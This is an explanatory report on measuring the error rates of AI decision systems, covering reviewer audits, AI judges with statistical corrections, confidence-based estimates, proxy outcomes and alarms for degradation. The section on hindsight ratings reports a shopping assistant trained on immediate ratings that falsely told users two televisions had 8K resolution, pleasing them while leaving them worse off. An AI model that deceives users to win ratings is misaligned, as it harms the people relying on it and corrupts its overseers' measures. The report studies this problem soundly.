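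Measuring an *f* of 2% to within half a point would take about 3,000 decisions known to be sound. Having a senior reviewer recheck every flag is usually less work. A sample of 3,000 reviews would produce about 107 flags. If the senior reviewer removed all the false ones, 48 would remain, or 1.6% of the sample. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimate that 2% of decisions were unsound.

Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flags will be false. Pinterest therefore publishes the uncorrected rate while the false-positive rate, *f*, is small, and considers applying the correction formula once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until staff have repeated the labelling and experts have checked the flags that contribute most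 to the rise.

An operator can measure *r* and *f* by mixing in cases for which experts have already established the right answer. Pinterest keeps a collection of such cases, which Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. Dobi and colleagues warn that a collection assembled for convenience can give the wrong error rates, since reviewers may do worse on risky or widely seen content, so they also send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

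### When errors are rare, reviewers miss more of them

People who seldom see a problem become less likely to report one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous cells called blasts. It reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students missed 51% of the blasts when only 10% of the images showed one. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the result worse, because a vote helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

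They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images that users saw had known answers, and users got feedback on these. The team varied the share of blasts among the images with known answers. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

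When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. With the 20% feedback, nine yes-or-no answers combined still missed 28% of the blasts. The best result with that feedback came from averaging nine probabilities and using images with known answers to correct the systematic underestimates, first for each person and then for the group. This reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting only the individual answers made misses more common.

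Most audits would have fewer errors to find than either experiment, and their reviewers would usually be better trained, so these miss rates may not apply to them. A weighted sample should help reviewers stay alert, because in the earlier example it raises the share of cases with an error from 2% to 6%. The operator should measure *r* and *f* with the same mix of cases, because both can change with the mix.

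### Two reviewers for each decision

Two reviewers who judge the same cases separately can provide an estimate of the errors that both missed. Biologists count wild animals in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If reviewer A finds *a* errors, reviewer B finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, then

total errors = *a* × *b*/*c*

Suppose reviewer A finds 48 errors in 3,000 decisions, reviewer B finds 45, and 36 are on both lists. Together they have found 57 errors. The formula estimates the total as 48 × 45/36, or 60, so there are probably three errors that neither found. Someone must first remove any correct decisions flagged as errors, because they would inflate the estimate.

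The formula assumes *independence*, meaning that B is as likely to catch an error that A missed as one that A found. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 35 of the 60 errors are obvious and both reviewers find them all. The other 25 are subtle, and each reviewer finds five of them, with only one in common. Each reviewer has then found 40 errors, 36 of which the other also found, and the formula gives a total of 44. The estimated error rate is 1.5% when the true rate is 2%, and the reviewers' close agreement makes the estimate look reliable.

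Epping and colleagues found that reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors when errors are rare, which is another reason to expect the two-reviewer estimate to be too low. Meta may have two people label a sample and a third settle disagreements, but this does not solve the problem because the third person never sees an error that the first two both missed.

### Many AI judgements and a few trusted ones

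An *AI judge* is a language model that an operator instructs to assess decisions or other work. It can review far more cases than people can, but it makes systematic mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a method from 2023, uses a small random sample of expert reviews to measure those mistakes and subtract them:

estimate = *p* − (*a* − *e*)

Here *p* is the share of decisions in the large set that the AI flags. In the small set, which both the AI and the experts have reviewed, *a* is the share the AI flags and *e* is the share the experts flag.

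Suppose the AI judges 50,000 decisions and flags 1,145, or 2.29%. Experts and the AI both review another 1,000. The AI flags 23 of them, and the experts flag 20. The AI's rate is therefore 0.3 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 1.99%.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the AI's judgements count:

estimate = *e* + *λ*(*p* − *a*)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI's judgements. The best value depends on how closely those judgements follow the experts'. The table compares the methods for two AI judges when the true rate is 2%, with 50,000 AI judgements and 1,000 expert reviews. The margins are in percentage points.

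| Method | Judge catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | Judge catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AI judgements alone | 2.29% ± 0.13 | 3.56% ± 0.16 |
| Expert reviews alone | 2% ± 0.87 | 2% ± 0.87 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2% ± 0.58 | 2% ± 1.21 |
| PPI | 2% ± 0.53 | 2% ± 0.96 |
| PPI++ | 2% ± 0.48 | 2% ± 0.70 |

The two estimates based only on AI judgements have the narrowest margins of error, but the true rate lies outside both. With the weaker judge, ordinary PPI is less precise than ignoring the AI, because the judge's false flags add more noise than its correct ones remove. The Rogan-Gladen formula is even less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen, and that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ with the best *λ* matches the most efficient method the paper derives.

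These corrections assume that the experts' verdicts are correct. If the experts miss a fifth of the errors, the corrected estimate will leave them out too.

#### Evidence on AI judges

An AI judge can agree with people on most cases and still favour one of the systems it compares, for example because that system's answers are longer. Its raw results can therefore be unsafe to use even when agreement is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, where a sound test should find a difference only 5% of the time. In one case, tests on the judge's raw verdicts found a false difference about 37% of the time, although its agreement with people on yes-or-no verdicts was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, which many researchers read as "almost perfect".

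Arawjo also gives a formula for how many expert reviews the combined data are worth:

effective reviews = *m*/(1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

Experts review *m* of the *N* cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their verdicts and the AI's. In the table, the 1,000 expert reviews are equivalent to about 3,200 with the better AI judge and 1,500 with the weaker one. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

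The cases that experts label must be a random sample, and nobody should have used them to improve the judge's instructions, since the judge would then look more accurate on them than on other cases. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels per group, which is far too few for rare errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 30 will usually contain one error or none.

A judge's accuracy can also change with the system it assesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested AI judges on exam answers from two language models. For biology, one judge's *r* − *f*, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. An operator that replaces its AI system therefore needs expert reviews of the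 new system's decisions, even if it keeps the same judge.

Dobi and colleagues report more encouraging results from Pinterest, where the AI's accuracy on expert-checked cases was within about 3.2% of that of human reviewers, at less than a tenth of the cost. But they found that some models caught a much larger share of violations than others, and they repeat the checks whenever the AI changes. Arawjo notes that AI judges can also favour their own output, so an operator should be wary of using the same model to make decisions and review them.

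### Checking reviewers against later outcomes

Once enough time has passed for harm to appear, the operator can check how well the reviewers' verdicts predicted it. For example, if reviewers judged 3,000 loan approvals a year ago and the lender left those decisions in place, the lender can now compare the verdicts with how the loans turned out.

| Reviewers' verdict | Approvals | Defaults within 12 months | Default rate |
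|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Justified | 2,940 | 44 | 1.5% |

The verdicts were informative, since loans whose approval the reviewers judged wrong defaulted about 33 times as often as the others. But most of the defaults came from approvals the reviewers considered sound. Sound approvals can still end in default, so these may not be reviewers' mistakes. To check whether they are, the lender could give the 44 files to new reviewers, mixed with files from repaid loans and with all the outcomes hidden.

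The table can also be used to make a rough forecast of harm from a new review. If reviewers judge 4% of this month's approvals to be wrong, the expected default rate is 4% × 50% + 96% × 1.5%, or 3.4%, up from 2.5% a year ago. The 50% comes from only 60 loans and could easily be 37% or 63%, which would put the forecast between 2.9% and 4.0%. The forecast also assumes that reviewers still recognise the same share of risky loans. A new kind of false document that neither the model nor the reviewers detect would raise the default rate without changing the forecast.

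Card companies can check their investigators in a similar way, because customers' later disputes also cover payments that raised an alert. If an investigator cleared a payment and the cardholder later disputes it, the investigator probably made a mistake. The lack of a dispute is weaker evidence that the investigator was right, because undisputed payments count as genuine by default.

This comparison becomes unreliable when staff act on the reviews. If a lender cancels the loans that reviewers call wrong, correct verdicts will look like false alarms, as the hospital's warnings did. The lender can instead ask reviewers to judge approvals from a year or more ago, showing them only the information the model had at the time. The outcomes are already known, so the lender can score the reviewers the same week, without leaving a bad decision in place to learn its outcome.

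## Estimating errors from model confidence and early indicators

Many AI systems already assign each decision a probability of harm. An operator can use those probabilities to estimate the error rate on the day of the decisions, without waiting for reviewers.

### Averaging the model's probabilities

Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans. The model gives 6,000 of them a 1% risk of default within 12 months, 3,000 a 2% risk and 1,000 an 8% risk. If these probabilities are calibrated, the lender should expect 60 + 60 + 80 = 200 defaults, an error rate of 2%. In symbols, if *p* is the predicted risk of each approved loan, then

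estimated error rate = sum of *p* / number of approved loans

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, applied the same idea to accuracy, estimating it by averaging the probability that each of the model's answers is right. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, this estimate is correct on average and gets closer to the true accuracy as cases accumulate. In their tests on artificial data, it often beat more complicated methods, although the best method varied widely from case to case.

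Even with perfect probabilities, the number of defaults would vary by chance. Its variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives a 95% range of about 173 to 227 here. This range does not account for errors in the probabilities.

The same sums give a *confusion matrix*, the table of right and wrong answers from which analysts calculate precision and recall. In the earlier fraud example, the model flagged 500 of 10,000 payments. Suppose those 500 have an average fraud probability of 24% and the rest average 0.84%.

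| Group | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | Sum of *p* over flagged payments | 120 |
| Genuine payments flagged | Sum of (1 − *p*) over flagged payments | 380 |
| Frauds missed | Sum of *p* over the other payments | 80 |
| Genuine payments let through | Sum of (1 − *p*) over the other payments | 9,420 |

The estimated precision is 120/500, or 24%, and the estimated recall is 120/200, or 60%. The company would get the same figures from the final labels, but months later.

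The estimate depends on the model's calibration, which the operator has to check on decisions whose full follow-up period has ended. If the true harm rate is 2% but the model learned from provisional labels when only 40% of the harms had surfaced, its probabilities would average 0.8%, and so would the estimate. The check should also use approved cases, because probabilities that are right on average for all applicants may still be too low for the ones the system approves.

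### Correcting for a changed mix of cases

Probabilities that were right last year can be wrong this year if the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a lender has 10,000 older loans to which the model gave a 2% risk. Existing customers took 7,500 of them and defaulted at a rate of 1%, while new customers took 2,500 and defaulted at a rate of 5%. There were 200 defaults in total, so the 2% was right overall. If new customers take half of the next 10,000 loans and each group defaults at the same rate as before, the overall rate will be 3%, even if the model still scores every loan at 2%.

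Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose a correction for this called *PAPE* (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation). The analyst first trains a separate classifier to tell older cases from recent ones. If it gives an older case a probability *h* of being recent, that case gets the weight

*w* = (number of older cases / number of recent cases) × *h*/(1 − *h*)

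In the example, two-thirds of all the loans to new customers are recent, so each older one gets a weight of 2. Among loans to existing customers, 40% are recent, so each older one gets a weight of two-thirds. The analyst then uses the weighted older loans to find the default rate that a score of 2% now corresponds to. After weighting, there are 250 defaults among new customers and 50 among existing ones. That is 300 in 10,000, or 3%, so the analyst changes each score of 2% to 3%. Averaging the adjusted scores over the recent loans gives the right error rate.

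A simpler method, importance weighting, applies the same weights to the old outcomes and calculates the error rate directly from them. PAPE tends to give less noisy estimates because it averages probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes.

#### How accurate the estimates were

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census records from 2015 to 2018, with five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has a job, in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of model on the 2015 data, fitted the estimation methods to the 2016 data, and then estimated the models' performance in 2017 and 2018 without using the answers. This produced 959 usable combinations of model and data, and 36,557 batches of 2,000 people.

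The table gives each method's average error in standard errors. One standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone moves the result for a batch of 2,000, so even a perfect method would have an average error of about 0.8. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
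| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Calibrated probabilities, old mix | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In reverse testing, the analyst trains a new model on the old model's recent predictions and checks the new model against old labels. Three other methods, designed only for accuracy, had errors between 1.13 and 2.10 on that measure.

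Using calibrated probabilities produced most of the improvement, and correcting for the mix reduced the error by roughly another tenth. Białek and colleagues found that PAPE helped most when a model's performance had changed a lot. When the change was within two standard errors, assuming that it hadn't changed was accurate enough.

They also tried eight datasets from a benchmark called TableShift, where the recent data may differ from the old in more than the mix of cases. PAPE was again the best method, but its average error in estimating accuracy was 1.52. Neither test provides much evidence about rare harms, since having a job is far more common among people than fraud is among payments. The method also needs older cases that resemble the recent ones. If a lender starts lending to students for the first time, it has no old student loans to weight more heavily.

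### When the link between inputs and harm changes

These methods assume that cases with the same recorded features are as likely to cause harm as they used to be. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels.

PAPE can underestimate fraud when thieves adopt a new method. Suppose they learn to copy the devices and buying habits of a shop's regular customers. Among 10,000 approved payments with an average predicted fraud risk of 2%, they replace 200 genuine payments with stolen-card payments that look the same. The average prediction is still 2%, but the true fraud rate is now about 4%. PAPE makes no correction because the recorded mix of payments has not changed. If the thieves' payments looked safer than average, the estimated fraud rate would fall while the true rate rose.

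Białek and colleagues state that PAPE does not work in this situation, and that estimating performance without labels requires an assumption about what has changed. A recession causes the same problem for a lender, because borrowers with the same income and credit record become more likely to default.

A rise in the average score is a useful sign that riskier cases are arriving, but a steady average is weak evidence that the error rate is steady, especially when people are trying to deceive the model.

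### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard try to narrow this gap with *PRODEM*, a system that adds a second model to predict when the fraud model is wrong. Suppose the fraud model learned from payments made from January to June. Once the labels for July to September arrive, the second model learns from the fraud model's mistakes in those three months. It can be larger and slower than the fraud model because no customer is waiting for its answer.

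The operator then runs both models on recent payments that have no labels yet. When the second model predicts an error, the payment counts as a false alarm if the fraud model flagged it and as a missed fraud if the fraud model let it through. These counts give an estimated confusion matrix.

Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two private datasets from a payment network. One covered nine months, with more than 3 million card transactions a month. They report that PRODEM detected failing models before the labels arrived, and did so better than statistical tests for changes in the data.

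PRODEM's main advantage is its newer labels. If a type of fraud spread in August and the fraud model misses it, the second model can learn to recognise it and count similar payments in December as probable errors, even though the fraud model would still give them low probabilities. But a fraud method that first appeared in November is in neither model's training data. Both models also use the same inputs, so neither can distinguish a fraudulent payment from a genuine one that looks identical.

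PRODEM's method of counting errors is also weak when harm is rare. It counts a payment as an error only if the predicted chance of error exceeds a cut-off. If each of 10,000 approvals has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, a cut-off of 50% gives an estimate of no missed frauds, while adding up the probabilities gives 200. Sethi and colleagues choose the cut-off from past data, which can make the count roughly right at first, but it may not stay right when the fraud rate changes. Their formula for the share of fraud losses that the model prevents also divides by the true value of all fraud, which an operator would have to estimate until the labels arrive.

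### Early indicators of harm

A *proxy outcome* is an early measurement, such as a missed first payment, a complaint or a user's rating, that an operator uses in place of the late outcome. Unlike a model's score, a proxy appears after the decision, so it can reveal a change that did not show in the inputs.

Suppose that among a lender's older loans, 30% of the borrowers who missed their first payment defaulted within 12 months, compared with 1% of the others. If 3.5% of the borrowers in a new cohort miss their first payment, the forecast default rate is 3.5% × 30% + 96.5% × 1%, or 2.0%. If 7% miss it, the forecast is 3.0%. The lender can make this forecast after about a month.

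Companies also use early signals to train models. *Mind the gap* describes systems at Meta that predict which customers will not pay. The systems learn from signals that appear soon after each transaction, because the true labels take weeks or months to arrive. These signals are noisier than the true labels but more current. In a live test, using them increased revenue, even after subtracting unpaid bills. This is good evidence that the signals improve decisions, but they could still give a wrong estimate of the error rate.

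#### What a valid proxy requires

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for using a proxy to compare treatments: the treatment must not help predict the final outcome once the proxy and the features of the case are known. For two versions of a lending model, otherwise similar borrowers who missed the first payment must be equally likely to default whichever version approved them, and the same must be true of borrowers who paid on time.

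An early indicator that correlated strongly with defaults in old data can still give wrong forecasts when the model changes. Suppose a new version approves more people who can make the first payment out of the loan itself but run out of money by month six. The share who miss the first payment stays at 3.5%, so the forecast default rate is still 2.0%. But if 3% of the borrowers who made the first payment on time later default, the true rate is 3.9%.

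### Combining several proxies

One proxy rarely captures every way a decision can cause harm. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single forecast. Their method uses two sets of data:

- Older records contain the proxies and the final outcome. The analyst uses them to predict the outcome from the proxies, and the prediction is the *surrogate index*.
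- A recent experiment contains the proxies and shows which version handled each case, but the final outcomes are not known yet. The analyst calculates the index for every case and compares the averages for the two versions.

In symbols, with *S* for the proxies, *X* for the features known before the decision and *Y* for the final outcome,

index = E[*Y* given *S* and *X*]

estimated effect = average index under the new version − average index under the old version

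If the prediction is linear, the analyst multiplies the change in each proxy by its coefficient and adds the results. Suppose a new version raises missed first payments by 1 percentage point and early complaints by 2 points, and the coefficients from older loans are 0.25 and 0.05. The estimated increase in defaults is 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.35 percentage points.

The method needs three assumptions. The assignment of cases to versions must be random, or equivalent to random once the analyst adjusts for known features. The proxies together must meet Prentice's condition, which is easier with several proxies because fewer harms can bypass all of them. And the link between the proxies and the outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. A recession could violate this third assumption, just as it violates the assumption behind PAPE.

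An analyst cannot test Prentice's condition with these two datasets, since neither contains the version, the proxies and the final outcome together. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of proxies that led to the right conclusion in completed experiments.

One example comes from a job-training programme that ran as an experiment in four parts of California. Researchers set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them from early data there. They learned the link between early and late outcomes from the other three places, ignoring who had received the training. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The smaller standard error is trustworthy only if the method's assumptions hold, because it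 does not include the bias that arises when early data are a poor proxy for long-term outcomes.

A combined index can also work better than an early version of the outcome alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company chose which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

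#### When the proxy improves and the outcome worsens

A change can improve a proxy but make the final outcome worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of an online service whose users become more active in the short term but are more likely to leave in the long term. The paradox can occur when the change affects the outcome in a way the proxies do not measure, or when an unmeasured factor affects both the proxy and the outcome.

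Suppose a new version of the lending system texts borrowers on the day their first payment is due, and this halves missed first payments to 1.75%. The forecast default rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. But most borrowers who missed that payment were short of money, and a reminder doesn't fix that. The shortage caused both the missed payments and the later defaults, so preventing missed payments may not prevent defaults. If some borrowers pay on time by taking out a more expensive loan elsewhere, defaults will rise. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for such hidden causes, but an operator would still be wise to distrust any proxy that the system can improve directly.

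### How the index did in Netflix experiments

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the index on 200 finished experiments at Netflix. The company had randomly assigned members to different versions of its recommendation software, including 1,098 new ones. The study used the first 14 days of data to predict each new version's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect.

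The two methods reportedly reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the versions had no significant effect over 63 days, so the 95% is less impressive than it seems. The published figures also conflict. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of the versions, compared with about 79% for the full measurement, so the two must have disagreed at least 7.5% of the time and agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

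The results for beneficial changes are more informative. The index identified 65% of the versions that had a significant benefit over 63 days. Of the versions it would have approved, 79% had such a benefit, and none was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, which is feasible when each takes two weeks instead of two months. An operator looking for harm cannot make up for missed cases so easily by running more experiments, because an undetected harmful version stays in use.

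Netflix's prediction was also unusually easy. The outcome was a daily average over 63 days, and the proxy was the same average over the first 14, so more than a fifth of the outcome was already known. Netflix has since used 123 past experiments to justify a better proxy, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), and has calculated it for 257 experiments.

Harm from an AI decision is usually a rare, single event with no early form that can be measured daily. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, participants say that simple proxies based on such early measurements may perform poorly for infrequent events, new products and radical changes to existing products.

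### A breast-screening trial with an early and a late result

The Swedish MASAI trial shows how an early result and a late one can differ. It tested whether AI could safely reduce the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read every image. In the other group, software scored each image's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

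*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported interim results for about 80,000 women randomly assigned to one of these two methods.

| Interim result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back for tests | 861 | 817 |
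| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings and found 20% more cancers, though the increase in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. This analysis was meant to check safety, and the detection rate was well above 3 per 1,000, the limit below which the trial might have stopped.

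#### Why the early result could not settle the question

The trial's main question was the number of interval cancers. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so finding 41 more at screening seems to mean missing 41 fewer, but finding a cancer at screening does not always prevent an interval cancer. Of the 41 additional cancers, 22 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those would never have harmed the patient. Others might have grown so slowly that the next routine screening would have found them in time.

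Results from earlier technology are a reason for caution. Lång and colleagues point out that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but that researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. An older kind of computer assistance found about a third more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones.

Interval cancers are so rare that the trial needed 100,000 women and at least two years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of showing that AI did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%.

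#### The result after two years

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the main result for almost 106,000 women. It was published in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below the trial's limit of 1.20, so AI met the trial's standard for being not much worse. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

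The early measure correctly indicated a benefit but would have been a poor guide to its size. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, a rise of 29%. That is 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women, but the AI group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven additional cancers found.

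Gommers and colleagues also report that *sensitivity*, the medical term for recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the early measure, the number of cancers found at screening. Even with as many interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 78%, because the additional cancers found at screening raise sensitivity whether or not they would have caused harm.

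The trial used version 1.7 of the software, which had meanwhile been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. Screen-detected cancers alone would have shown a clear improvement, although the newer version was no better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had missed.

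### Ratings before and after the consequences

Companies often judge AI assistants by asking users for a rating at the end of a conversation. They also train assistants on such ratings through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which makes highly rated answers more likely. A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how well it will work out, and the assistant's answer influences that guess.

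*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a shopping assistant, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulation had shown what happened next. The second method is called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A language model played the users during training. The assistants could see each product's full details, while the users had to ask for them.

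They then recruited 200 people to choose products with one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
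| Rating before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that does not meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. A manager who saw only the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good, or slightly preferred the one that left users worse off on average. In one example, that assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

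Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings were related to the real benefit for the assistant trained on hindsight, but found no significant relationship for the one trained on immediate ratings. In their simulations, satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate ratings while the real benefit fell. An immediate rating can therefore be a reasonable proxy until a company trains its system to raise it. A company that does so needs a different measure to check the results, such as a second rating from a random sample of users later.

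That second rating was easy to get in the experiment because participants learned the outcome within the same session and had not spent their own money. Someone who asks an assistant which university course to take may not know for a year whether the advice was good. The second rating would then also arrive late, and some people would not have answered yet while others never would.

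## Detecting that a system has become worse

An operator can find out early whether a system has become worse by comparing a new cohort's known harms with the number that older cohorts had at the same age. In the running example, each of the old version's monthly cohorts had 20 known harms after one month, while the new version's first cohort has 40. At an error rate of 2%, chance alone would almost never produce that many. The dashboard's overall rate is 0.69%, only slightly above the 0.64% it would have been without the update.

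For several cohorts together, the operator adds up what each should have shown by now:

expected harms = sum of (decisions × usual horizon error rate × maturity)

The maturities come from older cohorts, as in the chain ladder. The alarm depends on how far the actual count exceeds this sum.

The expected count is an estimate. If the operator knows the usual first-month figure only from the old version's three cohorts, it is based on just 60 harms. An exact test comparing 40 harms in 10,000 new decisions with 60 in 30,000 old ones gives a probability of about one in 1,500 that so many harms would occur if the new version were no worse, instead of the earlier figure of one in 20,000. Harms also tend to come in clusters, which makes counts vary more than a Poisson model implies. If the variance of past counts was three times the Poisson value, 40 is only 2.6 standard deviations above 20, instead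 of 4.5. The operator should check the variance in old data before setting an alarm.

### Volume, speed and repeated looks

A smaller operator must wait longer for the same evidence. The table shows a system that makes 1,000 decisions a month, after an update that doubles its error rate from 2% to 4%. The counts are cumulative and cover all of the new version's cohorts.

| Months since update | Harms expected at 2% | Harms seen | Chance of that many at 2% | Alarm level for a single look | Alarm level for repeated looks |
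|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 1.3% | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 0.04% | 23 | 26 |

The single-look levels keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% at each check, but the operator checks every month. Twelve independent checks at 5% would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The monthly counts are cumulative and therefore overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

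A *sequential test* sets a stricter threshold that allows for all the checks together. The version in the last column uses the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better a doubled rate explains the count than an unchanged one. With *c* harms seen and *μ* expected, it is

likelihood ratio = 2^*c* × exp(−*μ*)

If the rate has not risen, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the operator looks. In the example, the ratio is 2.2 after one month, 15 after two and 328 after three. The sequential test therefore raises the alarm in the third month, one month later than the single-look levels would have, but it produces fewer false alarms.

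At this volume, a first month without an alarm is little evidence that the system is no worse. Even if the error rate had doubled, the system would reach the first alarm level of eight harms only about 5% of the time.

Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the harm rate doubles and the test is tuned to the size of the increase, the ratio typically reaches 20 once about 8 harms would have been expected at the old rate. This happens in the third month at 1,000 decisions a month and in the first month at 10,000. With a test tuned to it, a 50% increase takes about 28 expected harms, which means the fifth month at the lower volume and the second at the higher. A 20% increase takes about 160, which means about a year at the lower volume and the fourth month at the higher.

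### Separate thresholds for each version and age

Manufacturers face the same problem when a factory starts to produce faulty parts. In *Early Detection of Reliability Problems Using Information From Warranty Databases*, Wu and Meeker (2002) designed an alarm and illustrated it with car warranty data. Their procedure counts claims separately for each production period and each age of the product, such as claims in the second month of use for cars built in March. Each count has its own threshold, and the procedure sets the thresholds together to control the overall probability of a false alarm. They also suggested charts that show which part of the data triggered the alarm.

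For an AI system, the model version and the month of decision replace the production period. The operator then has to divide the false-alarm probability between ages. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A multi-stage risk-adjusted control chart*, give each stage of monitoring a share in proportion to the claims expected in it. If stage *l* has expected claims *e*(*l*), its false-alarm probability is

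*α*(*l*) = *η* × *e*(*l*)

The constant *η* makes the combined probability, 1 − (1 − *α*(1)) × (1 − *α*(2)) × …, equal to the chosen total. A stage with little information therefore gets a small share of that total, which prevents many false alarms from sparse early data.

The next table applies this rule to one cohort of 10,000 approvals, with a total false-alarm probability of 5% over six months. It counts only each month's new harms.

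| Age in months | New harms expected at 2% | False-alarm probability | Alarm level | New harms expected at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.7% | 33 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.1% | 44 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.1% | 44 | 60 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.9% | 37 | 48 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.7% | 33 | 40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.6% | 28 | 32 |

If the rate doubles, the first month alone triggers the alarm almost nine times in ten. The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to each cohort, so an operator that starts a cohort every month should expect one roughly every 20 months.

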